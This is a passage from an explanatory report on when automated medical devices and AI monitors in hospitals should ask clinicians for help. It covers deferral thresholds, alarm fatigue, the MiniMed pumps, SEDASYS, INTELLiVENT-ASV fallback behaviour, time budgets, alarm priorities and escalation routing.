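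The number of requests is a bigger problem. In the diabetes simulator, decisions were made every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so deferring 40% of them means about 38 requests per patient per day. A unit with 20 such patients would receive about 760 a day. A higher c would reduce the number of requests but also lower the reward. In the HIV records, decisions were four to six months apart, so even frequent deferral would add little work.

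SLTD also assumes that whenever it defers, the clinician's policy takes effect at that step, with no queue, late reply or unexpected action by the clinician. In the diabetes test, the "clinician" was a policy trained by Q-learning. Joshi and colleagues say the method can allow for some variation in what clinicians do, but they leave large departures to future work.

Later research has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) covers predictions made in sequence, where an early error can cause later ones. The system can pass only the doubtful parts to an expert, or hand over the rest of the sequence once. With an infusion, the clinician would similarly either approve one dose or take over the pump. Taking over means fewer interruptions but gives up automatic control. In Joshi and colleagues' artificial problem, a method that handed over permanently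 earned 3.04, compared with 8.03 for SLTD, but that method also had no knowledge of the clinician's policy.

Mou and colleagues address changes in the expert's reliability. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers to the expert less when it drops. The system did better than standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated, and none of the tasks involved treatment.

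### How many alerts a ward would receive

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when unsafe decisions are rare. A 20-bed unit with one decision per bed every five minutes makes 20 × 288 = 5,760 decisions a day. If 0.1% are unsafe, that is about six a day. A detector that catches 90% of unsafe decisions (90% sensitivity) and raises no alert on 99% of safe ones (99% specificity) would produce about five correct alerts and 58 false ones a day.

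| Specificity | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 58 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 6 | 47% |

At 99% specificity, staff receive an alert every 23 minutes, and 11 out of 12 alerts are false. In both rows, the detector misses about four unsafe decisions a week.

The cost rule supports using the noisier detector if clinicians respond to the sixtieth alert of the day as well as they do to the first, because an 8% chance of error is above both the 2.5% and 6.25% thresholds. But if alarm fatigue from so many false alerts reduces their chance of preventing harm from 80% to 20%, the threshold without delay rises to 10%, and the alerts do more harm than good even though the detector is as accurate as before.

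The average over all alerts can also mislead by making the extra alerts from a looser setting look more useful than they are, so a designer should judge those extra alerts separately. Making a detector stricter usually reduces its sensitivity. Suppose raising specificity to 99.9% lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The unit loses about one true alert a day and avoids about 52 false ones. Only 2.2% of the lost alerts would have been true, which is below the 2.5% threshold, so the stricter setting is slightly better. If the harm counted as 200 instead of 100, the looser setting would be better.

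These calculations treat every decision as separate, but one patient with a poor sensor might trigger an alert every five minutes. Grouping repeated alerts into one episode can remove many of them without making the detector less sensitive to new problems.

### An insulin pump that asked too often

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first commercial insulin pump to adjust its own background dose using readings from a glucose sensor. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), the agency approved it in September 2016. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that its automatic mode changed the dose every five minutes, but users had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. They also had to enter the carbohydrate in their meals. If the pump lacked the information it needed, it could leave automatic mode and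 return control of the background dose to the user.

Many users of hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps stopped using automatic mode. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people who started the pump. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, 34% by six months and 33% by a year. Of the 26 who had stopped at a year, 16 gave sensor problems as a reason. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) describes a clinic where 16 of 83 young patients stopped within months, mainly because of calibrations and forced exits from automatic mode.

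Others kept the pump but used automatic mode less. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

Medtronic redesigned the algorithm to reduce these exits. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, tested the new version in 157 people for about three months. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic control and left it an average of 1.2 times a week, most often because they had turned it off or had not calibrated the sensor (about 0.3 times a week each). MDedge, a medical news site, called the number of exits "significantly less" than with the 670G but gave no figure for the older pump.

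The new algorithm went on sale in the MiniMed 780G. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, of which the system triggered 0.4 and users 0.5. According to *Chris reviews new features of the MiniMed™ 780G system*, a user's account on Medtronic's website, a newer sensor also removed the routine calibration tests.

The new version made fewer requests than the 670G and controlled glucose slightly better. In a trial that compared the two algorithms directly in 113 adolescents and young adults, which Carlson and colleagues summarise, glucose was in range 63% of the time with the 670G and 67% with the new version. *New closed-loop insulin systems* adds that the new version gave fewer alerts. Its automatic correction doses probably explain much of the improvement in control. Medtronic could cut the requests safely because it improved the parts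 of the system that caused them. Only raising the threshold for asking would have left the 670G relying on a sensor that needed calibration.

The cost rule applies to each interruption separately, but the 670G's users were reacting to all of them together. Someone who turns off automatic mode loses its protection against high and low glucose, including at night. A designer weighing the downsides of asking should therefore include the chance that users abandon the system. Intensive-care nurses don't wear the pumps they manage, but they can also switch off a mode that interrupts them too often.

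### How early should the call come?

Asking for help before a problem develops gives a clinician more time, but if the request comes very early, the problem may never appear. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge the timing of alerts from ICUGuardian, a monitoring system built on large language models. The system reviews a patient's record every hour and warns of deterioration or a coming need for treatment, such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure, but it does not give treatment itself.

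The team replayed records of 100 intensive-care stays, showing the system only the data available at each hour. Three physicians then reviewed 46 alerts, each paired with the time staff had started the treatment. They rated how appropriate a warning would be at each of the two times, from 1 to 5, without knowing which time came from the system.

The physicians scored the alert time at 3 or higher, which counted as acceptable, in 114 of 138 ratings (82.6%). The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment. Average ratings were 3.90 for alerts up to six hours ahead and 3.53 for those nine to 12 hours ahead. The average fell to 2.73 for alerts more than 12 hours ahead, although there were only five of these. The physicians preferred the alert time in 30% of ratings and the actual treatment time in 20%, and accepted both in 30%.

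All 46 rated alerts concerned treatments that patients went on to receive, so the ratings don't cover alerts that weren't followed by treatment. ICUGuardian gave 271 alerts about a coming need for treatment and caught 48 of 61 such events, but 195 of the alerts (72%) did not match an event that the team counted. Some of those may still have been useful. For 128 of the alerts, no such treatment was recorded at any point in the stay, yet 83 of those 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality. A doctor might have wanted to know about the abnormality and still decided against treatment.

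At that rate, a unit with 20 similar patients would receive about 17 of these alerts a day, plus others about deterioration. The same language model without ICUGuardian's memory and alert controls gave far more alerts (876) but caught fewer of the events (41%, compared with ICUGuardian's 79%).

Much of the difference came from how the systems handled repeat alerts. ICUGuardian withholds further alerts about an ongoing problem unless the problem worsens or returns. A simpler approach is to block repeats for a fixed time. For deterioration involving several organs, a 12-hour block cut a rule-based alarm's alerts from 45.3 to 5.9 per event caught, but the share of events it caught fell from 84.6% to 69.7%. ICUGuardian sent 2.6 alerts per event caught and caught 71.4% of events. Suppressing repeats did cause one of ICUGuardian's 13 missed treatment events.

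The records were old, so nobody could act on the alerts. Physicians found most of the reviewed times reasonable, but the study does not show that an earlier call would have helped the patient.

### Fixed, risk-weighted and workload-sensitive thresholds

With a fixed threshold, the system asks for help at the same probability of error for every decision. A risk-weighted threshold falls as the possible harm rises, and a workload-sensitive threshold also changes with how busy the clinicians are. The table applies the cost rule to three decisions, using illustrative values throughout. It assumes that asking has an 80% chance of preventing the harm and that delay does no harm. An interruption is weighted 2 on a quiet ward and 6 on a busy one.

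| Decision | Harm if wrong | Fixed | Risk-weighted | Workload-sensitive, busy ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cut in insulin | 10 | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Increase in insulin | 100 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Large cut in noradrenaline | 500 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

With the fixed threshold, the machine does not ask about the noradrenaline when it has a 4% chance of being wrong, although a call counts as a harm of 2 and would prevent an expected harm of 16. It does ask about the small insulin cut at 6%, where a call would prevent an expected harm of about 0.5. The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that staff can learn it and testers can check it. But Boominathan and colleagues point out that one set of thresholds fixes one trade-off between benefits and drawbacks. A fixed threshold also discards information, because it treats a prediction just past the threshold the same as a near-certain one.

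A risk-weighted threshold directs clinicians' attention to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning system for managing chronic disease that sends a decision to a clinician when either the uncertainty or the risk is high. Someone has to estimate the potential harm, however, and if the estimate is too low for a particular patient, the system can fail to ask for help when it should.

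Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a workload-sensitive rule for a language model that can queue questions for experts. The model defers when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the penalty for adding one more question to the queue. That penalty includes the expert's time and the extra wait for later questions. In their queueing model, if no more questions arrive and the experts clear at most one at a time, joining a queue of three adds four times the waiting penalty of joining an empty one.

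Their system also has to learn how reliable the language model is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If it becomes too confident about one type of question, it stops asking experts and never discovers the mistake. It therefore assumes the worst plausible accuracy until experts have reviewed enough answers, so it asks more often at first. A hospital could do something similar by having clinicians review a sample of the decisions on which the machine did not ask for help.

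*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue by modelling an expert's accuracy as a function of the work done so far. During training, it penalises the system for deferring more or less than a set share of cases. In the cost rule, fatigue lowers q. If q drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the basic threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.3%.

### Should a busy ward get fewer calls?

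A patient whose noradrenaline decision has a 1% chance of being wrong would get a doctor's review on the quiet ward in the table but not on the busy one. It is hard to defend giving a patient in the same condition less protection only because more people need attention. A hospital could also cut staff, let the thresholds rise and see fewer requests, which would make the staff shortage look like an improvement.

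The argument for sending fewer requests when clinicians are busy is that attention spent on one patient is unavailable to another. If a doctor spends ten minutes on a request with a 3% chance of error while one with a 40% chance waits, the first request delays help for the patient who is more likely to need it. Putting the most urgent requests first partly solves this problem without suppressing any of them.

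The objection is strongest when the queue is full. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system then cannot defer and gives its own answer, however doubtful. That may be tolerable for a service that answers routine questions, but a system controlling an infusion would have to make even its most doubtful decisions without a clinician's help.

It makes more sense to let workload affect only requests that involve little harm or can safely wait. The threshold for the small insulin cut can be higher on a busy night, but the noradrenaline threshold should stay at 0.5%. If no one on the ward can answer, the device should call someone elsewhere and restrict what it does in the meantime. It should also record every request it held back because of workload, so managers can see when the ward needed more staff.

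## Keeping the patient safe until someone answers

While a clinician is on the way, the patient's condition keeps changing and the device is still delivering a drug or ventilating the patient. Designers therefore have to choose what the device does until the clinician responds. The FDA advises manufacturers to plan fallback modes around the time staff need to react and reach the controls. It also warns that safe measures differ between patient groups, settings and clinical routines.

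### Stop, reduce, hold or switch to a preset

A device that can no longer control a treatment can stop it, reduce it, hold the last setting, or switch to a setting that staff entered in advance. The table shows roughly how soon each choice can become dangerous. The times are estimates for adults, based on how fast each treatment acts. A manufacturer would have to establish figures for its own patients.

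| Treatment | Stop | Reduce | Hold the last setting | Switch to a preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol for an endoscopy, patient breathing unaided | Rarely dangerous; the patient wakes within minutes | A minute or two if breathing has already stopped | A minute or two if the patient is too deeply sedated | As for holding, unless the preset is very low |
| Insulin | Hours, and soonest in type 1 diabetes | Hours | About an hour if feeding has stopped | About an hour if feeding has stopped, otherwise hours |
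| Noradrenaline | A few minutes at most | Minutes, depending on the size of the cut | Minutes if the patient is bleeding or recovering fast, hours if steady | Minutes if the preset is far from the current dose |
| Ventilator, patient making no effort to breathe | A few minutes at most | Minutes | Minutes if the lungs are getting worse, hours if steady | Minutes if the preset gives too little support |

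A system can safely stop propofol during an endoscopy because the patient can breathe without the machine and the drug wears off quickly. Stopping it during major surgery could leave a paralysed patient awake, so the safe state depends on the procedure as well as the drug.

Holding the last rate is usually the least bad choice for noradrenaline, but that rate may itself be wrong. If a controller as fast as Rinehart and colleagues' takes 30 seconds to detect a false reading, it may already have changed the rate two or three times in response. It should return to a rate from before the readings went bad. Switching to a preset rate is riskier. If staff entered 0.5 mg an hour in the morning and the patient now needs 1.5, the switch cuts the dose by two-thirds.

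A preset suits insulin better, because many patients have a background rate that works reasonably well without a sensor. The FDA gives a general example in which a device that loses its sensor alerts the user and continues the drug at a predetermined level. The last reliable reading should still influence the choice. If blood sugar was 5 mmol/L and falling when the signal disappeared, pausing insulin is safer than continuing the background rate, but the reverse is true if it was 12 mmol/L and steady.

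Any fallback the device uses while it waits needs a time limit. Keeping noradrenaline at the same rate for five minutes without a pressure reading may be reasonable, but doing so for an hour is reckless. When the limit runs out, the device should call more people. It should always let a clinician take over.

### How SEDASYS responded to trouble

SEDASYS, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave propofol to fairly healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. According to the FDA's 2013 approval summary, staff entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a loading dose over three minutes and then continued at that rate. It could pause, stop or lower the infusion by itself, but staff had to enter any increase.

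The machine monitored oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested the patient's responsiveness by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. It would not give propofol unless oxygen was available.

| What the machine detected | Oxygen flow | Propofol | Who restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpO2 of 96% or more | 2 litres a minute, unless staff set more | Continued | – |
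| SpO2 below 96% | 8 litres a minute | Continued | – |
| SpO2 of 92% (yellow alarm) | 8 litres a minute | Suspended | The machine, at a lower rate |
| SpO2 of 88% or less | 12 litres a minute | Still suspended | – |
| SpO2 of 85% or less, or apnoea (red alarm) | Set by SpO2 | Stopped | A clinician |
| Low blood pressure (red alarm) | Set by SpO2 | Continued unless the physician stopped it | – |

The machine raised the oxygen first, without asking, because a few minutes of extra oxygen carries little risk for most of these patients. But extra oxygen may also keep a patient's oxygen saturation (SpO2) good for longer after they stop breathing, which delays any alarm based on SpO2. A separate apnoea alarm detects that breathing has stopped without waiting for saturation to fall.

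Slow breathing could also trigger the yellow alarm. When the alarm went off, too much propofol was a likely cause, and briefly pausing the drug would do little harm. Restarting it automatically kept the patient from waking during the procedure. The lower rate made sense because the previous one had just proved too high.

The red alarm for apnoea or low oxygen meant the patient was in more serious trouble. The extra oxygen might clear the alarm even if the airway was still partly blocked. That is presumably why a clinician had to restart the drug, since only a person could check the airway and decide whether to continue.

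Low blood pressure also set off a red alarm, but the machine left the propofol running. The FDA explains that the cause may be a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, so cutting the drug may not be the right treatment. The machine also didn't adjust the drug for an abnormal heart rate, fast breathing or high exhaled carbon dioxide, because these signs are not closely tied to over-sedation. The alarm's colour therefore showed how urgently someone should look at the patient, and a separate rule determined what happened to the drug.

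In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, Egan similarly distinguishes alarms that restrict the drug from "advisories" that only inform staff. Egan had received consulting fees from Ethicon.

These safeguards had a large gap, because staff could still give an extra dose during a red alarm. Pressing a button delivered 0.25 mg per kilogram, as much as the infusion would deliver in 3 minutes 20 seconds at its maximum starting rate. The machine displayed a warning if the cause of the alarm was apnoea or low oxygen, but it blocked the button only for 90 seconds after each extra dose. There is a case for letting a clinician override a machine, but a second confirmation would have been sensible when the patient had stopped breathing.

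### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon tested SEDASYS at eight centres in 2007. Of 1,000 patients, 496 received propofol from the machine and 504 received the usual sedation, a benzodiazepine and an opioid given by a nurse under a doctor's direction. The main outcome was an oxygen-desaturation score that combined how far saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. Only falls lasting more than 15 seconds counted. For example, twenty seconds at 85% adds about 100 to the score.

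| Outcome | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean desaturation score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Mean desaturation score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients whose oxygen fell below 90%, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Patients with apnoea of over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Mean recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

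The difference in scores was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). Averages like these depend heavily on a few patients. Two of the eight centres accounted for about four-fifths of the total colonoscopy score in the usual-sedation group. But the machine's colonoscopy scores were also worst at those two centres, and the FDA found that its advantage in colonoscopy remained significant when those centres were excluded.

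The result for deep sedation went the other way. If both methods carried the same risk, a gap as large as 12 against 5 would occur by chance a little under one time in ten. Egan describes these episodes as rare and notes that they caused no breathing or circulation complications in the SEDASYS group. The FDA was more worried, because the machine would let staff without training in general anaesthesia give propofol. Some of the deeply sedated patients did not respond to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle.

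The safeguards seem to have been weakest when a patient was deeply sedated but still breathing well. The automatic stop depended on breathing and oxygen. If the patient failed to squeeze the handset, the machine limited increases in the infusion rate but did not block the extra-dose button, which staff used in 77% of colonoscopies done with the machine.

The trial can't show whether the alarms made patients safer. The two groups differed in drugs, dosing, monitoring and oxygen as well as alarms. Staff had to give the usual-sedation group at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but SEDASYS raised the flow automatically to 8 or 12. Long pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups, so the extra oxygen may explain much of the difference in the score. To isolate the effect of the automatic responses, researchers would have to compare SEDASYS with a version that sounded the same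 alarms but left staff to control the propofol.

The comparison also did not establish how reliably staff answered the alarms. As a condition of approval, the FDA ordered a further study of 866 patients to measure this. The FDA expected staff to respond to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would be enough to keep the restrictions on where hospitals could use the machine.

### Why SEDASYS left the market

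Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008, and an advisory panel backed the machine by eight votes to two in May 2009. But the FDA rejected it in 2010, and the company appealed, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses. The agency's objections included the episodes of deep sedation and a training programme whose effect on clinical outcomes nobody had tested.

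The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, with conditions. A trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as being on site to respond to an emergency. This left unclear how far away the person could be, which matters because a patient who has stopped breathing may not be able to wait even a few minutes. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* quotes Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the American Society of Anesthesiologists' review of the machine, as unsure whether "immediately available" meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building.

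Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016, less than a year into a limited rollout at four facilities. It said it was investing in faster-growing products and denied that safety had played a part. AORN reports that sales were weak and that the payment system discouraged the machine's use. SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional billed separately, while the machine's disposable parts came out of the facility's fixed payment for the procedure, so a hospital could lose money by using SEDASYS even though it cost less.

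Limits on which patients could be treated with the machine also shrank its market, and some facilities may have feared lawsuits. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) adds that the anaesthesiologists' society had campaigned against the machine, which slowed its adoption. Requiring an anaesthesia professional on site must also have weakened its main selling point.

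SEDASYS had one serious recall, which began in May 2015, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database kept by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit. Nothing in these accounts links the withdrawal to a failure of the alarms or automatic stops. At Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, where staff had used SEDASYS in more than 8,000 procedures, the head of gastroenterology reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction.

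### What INTELLiVENT-ASV does when a reading disappears

A ventilator must keep running when it loses a signal. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV HAMILTON-C6* (2024), INTELLiVENT-ASV keeps ventilating the patient while the affected control loop is frozen, but it handles carbon dioxide and oxygen differently.

When the ventilator loses the carbon dioxide reading, it holds the last valid minute-volume setting, or raises it to 100% of the standard value if it was lower. The minimum is probably there because a low setting is safe only while the machine can check that carbon dioxide isn't building up. The same loop also freezes if a patient weighing more than 40 kg seems to be taking over 60 breaths a minute for more than 30 seconds, because the software treats such a rate as invalid.

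When the SpO2 reading is lost, the ventilator keeps oxygen and PEEP at their current settings. The emergency jump to 100% oxygen stops working, because it depends on the same reading. If a patient on 30% oxygen gets worse during this time, the ventilator stays at 30% until the signal returns or someone intervenes.

A lost SpO2 reading triggers a medium-priority alarm, whereas a critically low reading triggers a high-priority one. That ranking is understandable because many signals are lost when a probe slips. But it is risky for a patient who needed frequent increases in oxygen just before the signal disappeared, so a higher priority would make sense then. Raising oxygen to 100% every time a probe slips would give many patients oxygen they don't need. A modest minimum oxygen level, similar to the minimum for minute volume, might be a fair compromise.

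Both loops restart automatically when a reliable signal returns, which is more lenient than SEDASYS's red alarm. This is reasonable if a probe slipped, because that fault is not evidence about the patient's condition. It is less reassuring if the signal disappeared because the patient went into shock, as may have happened to some of Arnal and colleagues' patients. The device could resume control but still alert someone to examine the patient.

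The largest trial of the mode, ACTiVE, can't show how well this works for the patients most likely to have misleading readings. Its protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* by Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, excluded people whose pulse oximetry was unreliable because of conditions such as carbon monoxide poisoning or sickle cell disease.

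### When a breathing trial fails

INTELLiVENT-ASV can also reduce its support to test whether a patient is ready to breathe alone. Hospitals have to switch on these automatic breathing trials, and Botta and colleagues left that choice to the clinicians. By default, a trial starts only between 8 am and 8 pm, after the patient has met a list of conditions for 30 minutes, such as needing no more than 40% oxygen and taking no more than 35 breaths a minute. The ventilator then cuts its minute-volume setting to 25% and usually lowers PEEP to 5 cmH2O.

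A trial normally lasts 30 minutes, but the ventilator ends it early if the patient struggles. The warning signs include a breathing rate that rises by more than half, breaths that become too small, and exhaled carbon dioxide that rises by more than 8 mmHg. The ventilator allows a sign to last three minutes in patients over 40 kg before ending the trial, but usually only 30 seconds in smaller patients, presumably because small children have less oxygen in reserve. It ends the trial immediately if the carbon dioxide level is very high or SpO2 is low enough to require emergency oxygen.

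After a failed trial, the ventilator sounds a medium-priority alarm, returns to its earlier settings and waits at least 30 minutes before trying again. This fallback is unusually well founded because the patient was stable on those settings less than an hour before. The ventilator also restores them after a successful trial, so the patient doesn't have to manage on minimal support while waiting for a physician to decide whether to remove the breathing tube.

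### Working out a time budget

A fallback has to protect the patient for as long as the response takes. These illustrative times are for a device that calls a nurse from elsewhere on the ward:

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The device detects the problem | 15 | 15 |
| The alarm reaches the nurse | 5 | 20 |
| The nurse arrives | 60 | 80 |
| The nurse assesses the patient | 30 | 110 |
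| The nurse acts | 10 | 120 |

If harm can begin 90 seconds after the problem starts, the nurse acts 30 seconds too late. The time budget, from detection to harm, is 75 seconds, but the steps after detection take 105.

Better electronics can't close this gap, because the response would still take 100 seconds even if detection and delivery took no time. Asking the nurse to act first and assess afterwards would bring the total to exactly 90 seconds, leaving no margin, and would add the risk of the wrong action. With the other steps unchanged, the nurse would have to arrive in less than 30 seconds to bring the total below 90. If someone is always within 20 seconds of the bedside, the total drops to 80 seconds.

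An earlier trigger can also help. If a reliable warning sign appears 40 seconds before the present trigger, the nurse can act at 80 seconds instead of 120. SEDASYS gained time this way with a yellow alarm at 92%, ahead of its red alarm at 85%. However, earlier triggers produce more false alarms.

The device can also delay the harm by acting itself. Suppose a machine raises the oxygen as soon as it detects a problem, and this postpones harm from 90 seconds to 180. The nurse then arrives a minute before the harm would occur. But the delay depends on the treatment and the patient. Pausing propofol doesn't remove the drug already in the body, and extra oxygen helps less if the airway is blocked. If the device can't reliably delay harm until someone arrives, automatic treatment should run only with a trained person at the bedside.

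A fallback that lasts through the typical response time may still be too short. If the nurse usually arrives in 60 seconds but takes three minutes in one call out of ten, a fallback that is safe for only two minutes would fail in a tenth of calls. Designers should base the calculation on a slow arrival, such as one from a night shift when another patient is also in trouble.

The device's own settings can use up the time as well. INTELLiVENT-ASV takes 30 seconds to declare a signal unreliable, which raises the total in the example from 120 seconds to 135. Staff can also silence its SpO2 and carbon dioxide alarms for two minutes. If a nurse silences one while replacing a probe and is then called away, the next alarm may appear on the screen without a sound, and up to two minutes could pass before anyone starts walking to the bed.

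## Writing the request and handing over control

A clinician who reaches the bed in time can still lose a minute or two working out what has happened. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, guidance from the infusion-pump project, divides a handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. Thresholds and time budgets determine when to hand over. The other three decisions depend on the wording of the request, its route through the hospital and the procedure at the bedside.

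### What the clinician needs to know

The FDA recommends that a device leaving automatic control show the amount of drug delivered, the history of the patient's vital signs, why it changed mode and how staff can fix the problem. A request for help also needs to state what decision the clinician must make and how much time is left to make it.

| What the request should give | What can go wrong without it |
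|---|---|
| The problem | Staff can't tell whether to run or to finish what they are doing |
| Its cause, if known | Staff treat a sensor fault as an illness, or the reverse |
| What the machine is doing now | Someone assumes that the drug has stopped when it is still running |
| Treatment already given | Staff add a dose to one that is still acting |
| Recent trends | A steady reading hides a rising dose |
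| The decision wanted | Someone silences the alarm and leaves |
| The time left | Staff answer requests in the wrong order |

Suppose a patient on an adaptive ventilator is getting worse. A poor message would be:

> Oxygenation controller: limit reached. Check patient.

A nurse two rooms away would not know which patient this was, which limit the ventilator had reached or how soon to come. A better message for the same problem would be:

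> Bed 12: SpO2 is falling despite more oxygen. The ventilator will reach 100% oxygen in about 10 minutes. In the past 20 minutes, SpO2 fell from 95% to 91% while oxygen rose from 40% to 80%, and peak airway pressure rose from 24 to 34 cmH2O. The cause is unknown. The SpO2 signal is good, and no leak was found. The ventilator is running and still raising oxygen. PEEP is at the staff limit of 10 cmH2O. Examine the patient now, then decide whether to change the PEEP limit or take over.

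The first two sentences of the message have to make sense on their own, because a nurse may see only those on a phone. The ten minutes is an estimate, projected from the recent trend, of when the ventilator will be unable to add more oxygen. The patient could be harmed sooner, so the message shouldn't present ten minutes as a safe time to wait.

The message also doesn't suggest a cause. Rising pressure could mean a blocked tube or air trapped around a lung, and a clinician who reads "probable blockage" may not look for the trapped air. The request shouldn't include a button on the phone for raising the PEEP limit either, because more pressure could make trapped air much worse. Someone has to examine the patient first.

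### Alarm priorities

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical equipment. Its 2020 amendment, which Europe adopted unchanged as CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007/A2:2021* (2021), links each alarm priority to what staff should do about their current work. *Re-Sounding Alarms*, a review of alarm design, describes the sounds introduced with the amendment. A second sound, such as one representing the heart and circulation, identifies the source of the alarm.

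| Priority | Response | Current work | Notes in the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate | Interrupt it | Ten |
| Medium | Prompt | Rearrange it | Three |
| Low | Awareness; action may follow later | Plan later work around it | One |

Manufacturers assign the priority based on how bad the harm would be and how quickly it would develop. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which reproduces guidance on the standard, classifies a problem as "immediate" if it can injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, "prompt" if it takes several to many minutes, and "delayed" if it takes many minutes to hours. Extreme lack of oxygen is immediate, while mild lack of oxygen is prompt. The request from bed 12 would probably start at medium priority and rise to high if the patient's oxygen saturation collapsed.

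The guidance recommends giving each request the lowest priority that the risk allows. If designers made every request high priority so that nobody missed one, staff couldn't tell which few can't wait.

A high-priority alarm may not be enough. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of "immediate" in which harm usually develops too fast to correct by hand. Har-El therefore calls automatic protection highly desirable, if not essential, where help would come too late even with a well-designed alarm.

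The controller's confidence should not directly set the priority of a request. If the controller has only 55% confidence in a small insulin change, it can hold the present dose and send a low-priority request. If it has 99% confidence that a noradrenaline syringe will run empty in three minutes, it should send a high-priority request.

The standard calls a notice, such as a reminder to take the next blood sample, an advisory rather than an alarm if it provides useful context but nobody relies on it to control a risk. A request for input is not an advisory if leaving it unanswered could harm the patient. The FDA treats any alert meant to control a risk as part of the alarm system, so a manufacturer can't avoid testing one by labelling it a "notification".

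In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said that an alert should interrupt them in proportion to how critical it is. They also admitted clicking quickly through alerts when they were busy with something important, such as writing admission orders. The study covered pop-ups in electronic records, but a nurse drawing up an urgent drug could easily dismiss a pump's alerts in the same way.

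### Routing, confirming and escalating

The standard separates remote alarm systems by what they guarantee. A one-way pager can't confirm that a message arrived, so it must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms. A distributed alarm system confirms that each device in the chain has received the alarm, and raises a fault if it can't. This shows that the alarm reached a phone, but the phone may be in a locker where no one will see it. A system with operator confirmation also sends back a reply from the person who received the alarm.

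The person who receives the request can accept or reject responsibility. Rejection is often the right answer, for example when a nurse receives a question that only a doctor can decide, and it can send the request to someone else. If neither reply arrives within a set period, the system records responsibility as undefined, which means that nobody is responding.

*Patient alarming just added a new layer of safety* (2024), a Philips sales brochure, describes a product that prompts staff to confirm alarms on a phone app when something disrupts delivery. The brochure gives no evidence that patients got help sooner.

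A request also has to reach the right person. AlertWatch AC, the monitoring software that Colquhoun and colleagues describe, takes the care team's contact details from the electronic record and pages or texts the appropriate member. If nobody updates the record at the change of shift, the request goes to a nurse who is no longer on duty.

The time budget determines how long each person gets to reply. Suppose the patient in bed 12 really does have ten minutes, and the doctor needs four minutes to arrive and two to assess the patient and act. The system must then call the doctor within four minutes. If it gives the bedside nurse one minute to accept and the nurse in charge another, and neither accepts, it can call the doctor after two minutes, with two minutes to spare. With a budget of 75 seconds, as in the earlier example, there is no time to try people in turn, so the device should call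 everyone at once.

A nurse may accept a request and then meet another emergency before reaching the bed. The standard allows acceptance to silence the alarm, but requires a way to withdraw the acceptance while the problem continues. A sensible design would pause escalation on acceptance and restart it if nobody had reached the bed after a minute or two. Once someone is there, repeating the same alarm adds nothing, and the standard classes an alarm about a condition staff already know of as one that needs no action.

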